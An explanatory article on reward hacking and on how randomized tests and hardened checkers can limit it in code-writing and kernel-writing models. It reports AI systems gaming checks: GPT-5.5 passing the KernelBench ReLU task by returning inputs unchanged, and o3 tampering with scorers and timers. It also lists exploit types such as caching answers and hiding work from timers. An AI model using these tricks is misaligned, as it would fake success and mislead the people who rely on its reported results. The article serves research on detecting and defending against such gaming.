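The theorem applies to any *Markov decision process* with finitely many states and actions. In such a process, the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Replacing some actions with random ones clearly keeps a game within this definition. Sticky actions seem to break it, because what happens also depends on the previous action. But if the state includes b, the last action carried out, the probability of moving to game position s′ is

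(1 − ς) p(s′ | s, a) + ς p(s′ | s, b)

where a is the agent's new choice and p describes the original game. This depends only on the enlarged state and the chosen action, so the theorem still applies, provided the agent knows which action the game last carried out.

The theorem does not cover observation noise or hidden physics, because it assumes that the agent sees the full state. A simpler argument covers both if the agent has memory. Skalse and colleagues use a version of this argument for policies that can depend on the past.

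We can plot each policy as a point on a graph, with its average proxy reward on the horizontal axis and its average true reward on the vertical axis. An agent can also toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies, then follow the chosen one for the whole episode. Its averages will lie on the straight line between the two policies' points, at a position that depends on the coin's weighting. Once all these mixtures are included, the points form a shape with no dents or holes.

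If that shape has any width, it contains two points, one of which is lower and farther to the right than the other. Moving to the lower point raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The only safe shapes are an upward-sloping line, on which both rewards rank all policies identically, and a vertical or horizontal line or a single point, where at least one reward is the same for every policy. Noise moves the points, but agents can still choose between policies at random, so the shape still has no dents or holes. Extreme noise could shrink it to a single point, but then nothing the agent did would affect either reward.

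This result is weaker than it sounds, as an example shows. Suppose that in a noisy boat race, three policies have these averages:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 95 | 95 |
| Circling for points | 90 | 0 |
| Drifting | 0 | 0 |

The noise has worked, because racing now earns the highest proxy reward, but the proxy is still hackable. An agent that races in half its episodes and drifts in the rest averages 47.5 on both rewards. If it switches to circling, its proxy reward nearly doubles and its true reward falls to zero. An agent that has only partly learned to race could make that switch during training and keep circling, much as the Bank Heist agent settled into its loop.

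Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even when considering only policies close to the best proxy reward, or only policies that rarely act at random. In the boat example, an agent that circles in one episode out of five averages 94 on the proxy, one point below the best possible, but its true reward is 76, a loss of 20 percent. If noise had reduced the proxy reward for circling to 45 points instead of 90, an agent one point below the best could circle in only one episode out of 50, and its true reward would fall by 2 percent.

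Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking, and they call their definition arguably too strict. It treats a negligible loss of true reward the same as a disastrous one, and it ignores how likely training is to reach the worse policy. They also find that if an agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, with no mixing, every true reward has at least one imperfect proxy that is safe. They therefore recommend preventing reward hacking by limiting which policies are possible or how hard training optimizes the proxy. Noise does neither directly, but it can still protect the true reward in practice if it pushes the payoff of every exploit, including those the designers haven't found, well below that of intended play.

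## Randomized tests for agents that write code

Developers often use *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* to train language models to write code. The model writes a program, a checker runs it on a set of tests, and the model earns a reward if the program passes. Passing the tests is the proxy reward. The true reward depends on whether the program also works on inputs that the tests leave out.

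A program with a *hard-coded answer* returns the expected output for each test input instead of computing it, much as the Brute replays memorized moves in Atari. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes two sources for these outputs: a file of test cases that the model opens, and a worked example in the problem statement. A program can also *cache* an answer by saving the result of an earlier run and returning it again. Both tricks need the test to repeat exactly, so fresh inputs should break them.

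### A function that passes three tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that says whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. The checker tries 1900 (no), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). One line is enough to pass:

return year == 2024

Now suppose the checker instead draws years at random from 1801 to 2200. That period has 97 leap years, and the function gets 96 of them wrong. It is still right 76 percent of the time, because most years are not leap years, but it passes 20 random tests in a row only about 0.4 percent of the time. In general, a program that is wrong on a fraction q of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability

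(1 − q)^n

Random tests are much less likely to catch rare errors. A function that accepts every year divisible by 4 except 1900 also passes the three fixed tests. In this range it gives the wrong answer only for 2100 and 2200, so it passes 20 random tests about 90 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of catching it would take about 600 random tests, while someone who knew the rule could catch it by testing 2100.

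Developers can also keep a fixed set of tests hidden. The model then can't copy the answers, but a wrong program that passes once will pass every time, so training keeps rewarding it. If the inputs change on each run, the same program passes only some of the time, much like an exploit under sticky actions.

Fresh inputs work only if the program cannot predict them and the checker has a trusted way to work out the right answer to each one. The program could predict them if the checker always started its random number generator from the same value, or *seed*.

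### Random inputs that are too alike

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, tests how well a model can write faster kernels for 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The checker compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and then measures the speedup, where 2× means half the running time.

KernelBench already fills its inputs with random numbers, but they usually all lie between 0 and 1. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had exploited this in a task called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. When the input had the test's exact dimensions, the model's program returned it unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374×. More random numbers from the same range would never have exposed the trick, because none of them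 would be negative. Randomizing the dimensions wouldn't have exposed it either, because the program ran a genuine kernel for any other size. The robot simulators that all let robots slide along walls have a similar problem.

Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions fixed and added three versions of each input, one multiplied by 3, one by 0.01 and one by −1. They tested seven models and took the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model's kernel passed the original check but failed a new one. Some of these failures were ordinary numerical errors, such as a formula that loses accuracy when its inputs are very large or very small.

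The new tests alone lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup on the simplest tasks from 1.37× to 1.17×. Its speedup across all tasks fell further, from 1.43× to 0.88×, mostly because the researchers had also turned on a standard hardware setting that makes PyTorch itself faster.

After both changes, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed them and both flagged the same six, of which the researchers judged four to be hacks and two legitimate. One of the four hacks looked up the wrong label for nearly every entry in a table of about a billion numbers. The kernel only had to return an average, and with random data the wrong average was almost the same as the right one, so randomness helped hide the error.

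The true count could be lower or higher than four. Another of the flagged kernels stopped multiplying a list of numbers once the running product reached zero, which gives the right answer for any finite inputs. A further 42 kernels were each flagged by only one of the two reviewers. Zhang and colleagues eliminated the four hacks by having the models write new kernels without seeing the test inputs or dimensions.

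Three other problems had a correct output of zero for every input. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, which gave speedups of 34× to 235×. Changing the test inputs could not catch this shortcut because zero was always correct, so the researchers dropped the problems.

Sakana AI ran into similar flaws. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that their system averaged a 3.13× speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49× after they excluded nearly 90 tasks they considered compromised. This drop does not measure the effect of randomization, because the researchers removed tasks rather than varying the inputs. They excluded many of the tasks because the PyTorch baseline was needlessly slow, and beating a slow baseline isn't necessarily an exploit. Their own benchmark, robust-kbench, does vary the inputs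 and starting values, but it also introduces new tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether to randomize dimensions as well. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) recommends it, arguing that a kernel should work for every size its operation allows. Zhang and colleagues object that good kernels often depend on knowing the size in advance. One of GPT-5.5's kernels ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly because it fixed a loop at 64 steps. Random sizes would make that kernel fail, and whether it should fail depends on what the designers wanted.

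### Exploits that work on any input

Other exploits target the checker. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes overfitting to visible tests from tampering with the tests, for example by weakening a check or changing the expected output. Randomizing the inputs makes no difference once a model has changed the test so that everything passes.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. In one case, o3 had to write a fast kernel, but its program found and returned the right answer that the scorer had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that the work seemed to take almost no time. In another, o3 changed how the scorer compared two values, so that any answer counted as correct.

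Random inputs can create an opening for exploits, because the checker has to compute a new answer each time and may leave it where the program can reach it. *Kevin* (2025) reports an accidental version of this in KernelBench. The checker ran PyTorch first, and the new kernel could then receive the same block of memory, with PyTorch's correct output still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass. The researchers fixed this by running the new kernel before PyTorch, without changing the test's inputs.

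METR found that o3 reward hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, one of its sets of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

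Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), it hacked in 80 percent of attempts with the original prompt and 95 percent when told to use only methods the designers likely intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the increase could be due to chance.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, gives a rough idea of how many exploits fresh inputs could stop. Its checks flagged 589 submissions, 14.5 percent of the total. The table shows the four most common types of exploit, and its last column is an inference from how each type works.

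| Exploit | Submissions | Would fresh inputs stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower precision | 259 | Only if the error became too large |
| Changing the timing functions | 134 | No |
| Hiding work from the timer | 100 | No |
| Replaying a cached answer | 67 | Yes, if the checker verifies the timed runs |

Only 11 percent of the flagged submissions cached answers, saving correct results during the accuracy check and replaying them during the timing runs. New inputs in the timing runs would make the saved results wrong, but the checker would detect this only if it also tested the outputs of those runs.

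Some programs return the right answer to every input without doing the assigned work. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists submissions that call the existing PyTorch operation, or that define a new kernel and never use it. *CANN Bench* (2026) deals with this by giving credit for speed only when it detects the submitted kernel running. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) protects its timer and accuracy checks by running them in separate processes that the kernel cannot reach.

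### Training on fixed and varied tests

No study described here isolates the effect of fresh random inputs on models trained to write ordinary programs. Two training experiments come close, but their results suggest different conclusions.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule that explains which ones go east. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also hard-code the answer by listing the eastbound trains by number, such as train 0 and train 3. A checker that tests only whether each train gets the right label will accept the list.

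The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps each. One copy earned its reward on the original puzzle. For the other, the checker first renamed all the trains and cars, which leaves a real rule correct but makes a list of names useless. Without renaming, the reward began to exceed the score on renamed puzzles after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With renaming, the gap stayed near zero.

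This is strong evidence that variation can keep a model from starting to hard-code answers, because the two runs differed only in the checker. But there was only one run of each kind, and the answers were logical rules, not ordinary code. Renaming also removes only the shortcuts that depend on names. A model could still list a full description of each eastbound train, down to the color of every car, and pass both checks. The gap would stay at zero in that case, so the experiment can't rule out that the model switched to this shortcut.

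Helff and colleagues also tested existing models on 1,000 of these puzzles. On the hardest 250, GPT-5 nano gave 184 answers that passed only with the original names, while the larger GPT-5 gave one. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort but more than 80 at high effort.

A separate experiment on ordinary code found much less harm from weak tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and others used about 105 automatically generated ones. The main comparison used five pairs of 400-step runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

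The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On problems held out from training, scored with the larger test sets, they did 0.20 points worse, with a 90 percent interval from 0.74 points worse to 0.42 points better. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned reward on the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that about half were wrong, while many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests.

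The wrong programs looked like ordinary mistakes. A search found no signs of deliberate hacking, and untrained models already made many of the same errors. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, even in a longer run of 800 steps. So the larger test sets made the reward more accurate but hardly changed what the models learned.

The two results are compatible. Helff and colleagues used a larger model and a task with one simple shortcut that worked on every puzzle, while a wrong Python program usually helps with only one problem. Zhang makes no claim about larger models. The extra tests in that experiment stayed the same throughout training, so it shows the effect of adding tests but not of changing them during training.

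Randomizing the tests also differs from having random errors in the verdicts. Zhang cites earlier work in which random errors in up to 15 percent of verdicts did little harm to training. Those errors tend to average out, but a gap in a fixed set of tests rewards the same wrong program every time.

### Hidden tests and hardened benchmarks

Hidden tests catch wrong programs that pass the visible ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that expanding the tests for HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, by a factor of 80 lowered pass rates by up to 19 to 29 percent. Longer tasks allow more such failures. In *SpecBench* (2026), the worst gaps between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

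These gaps overstate the amount of gaming, because a program can fail a hidden test through an ordinary bug. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore counts a program as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model reviewing the code was very good at spotting clear cases of reward hacking, and that hidden tests added little.

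A fixed set of hidden tests can also let wrong code pass. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which an attacker looked for wrong repairs that passed the tests. The attacker found one for 18.4 percent of sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5 percent after repeated attempts. Adding tests does not easily fix this, because 61.9 percent of the tests that language models wrote to close the gaps were defective and rejected the correct repair.

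Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tried to repair checkers automatically in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. One model looks for an exploit, another changes the checker to block it, and a legitimate solution then has to pass the new checker. The researchers measured the results with attacks by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used one KernelBench task, whose checker is shared by the other simple tasks, and 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work.

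| Attempts that passed the checker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, publicly known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, the attacker's own exploits | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, publicly known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, the attacker's own exploits | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

Unpredictable random seeds were one of six kinds of defense in the final KernelBench checker. The others included separate processes, more careful timing and protection against programs that inspect or alter the checker. Zhong and colleagues did not test the seeds alone, so it is unknown how much the seeds contributed. The checker rejected every honest solution until the researchers had a model relax two of its defenses.

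Some Terminal Bench tasks have no reliable check. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the test environment.

Good defenses can stop exploits from earning rewards without stopping agents from trying them. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but none earned a reward. The attempts used 5 to 45 percent as much text as honest work on the same task.

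The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar defenses in training. The developers graded each program in a separate environment, so that changes the model made to its own environment could not affect the grade. They also removed later versions of the code that might reveal the solution. A second model examined programs that passed, and a program earned no reward if that model found a successful hack in it.
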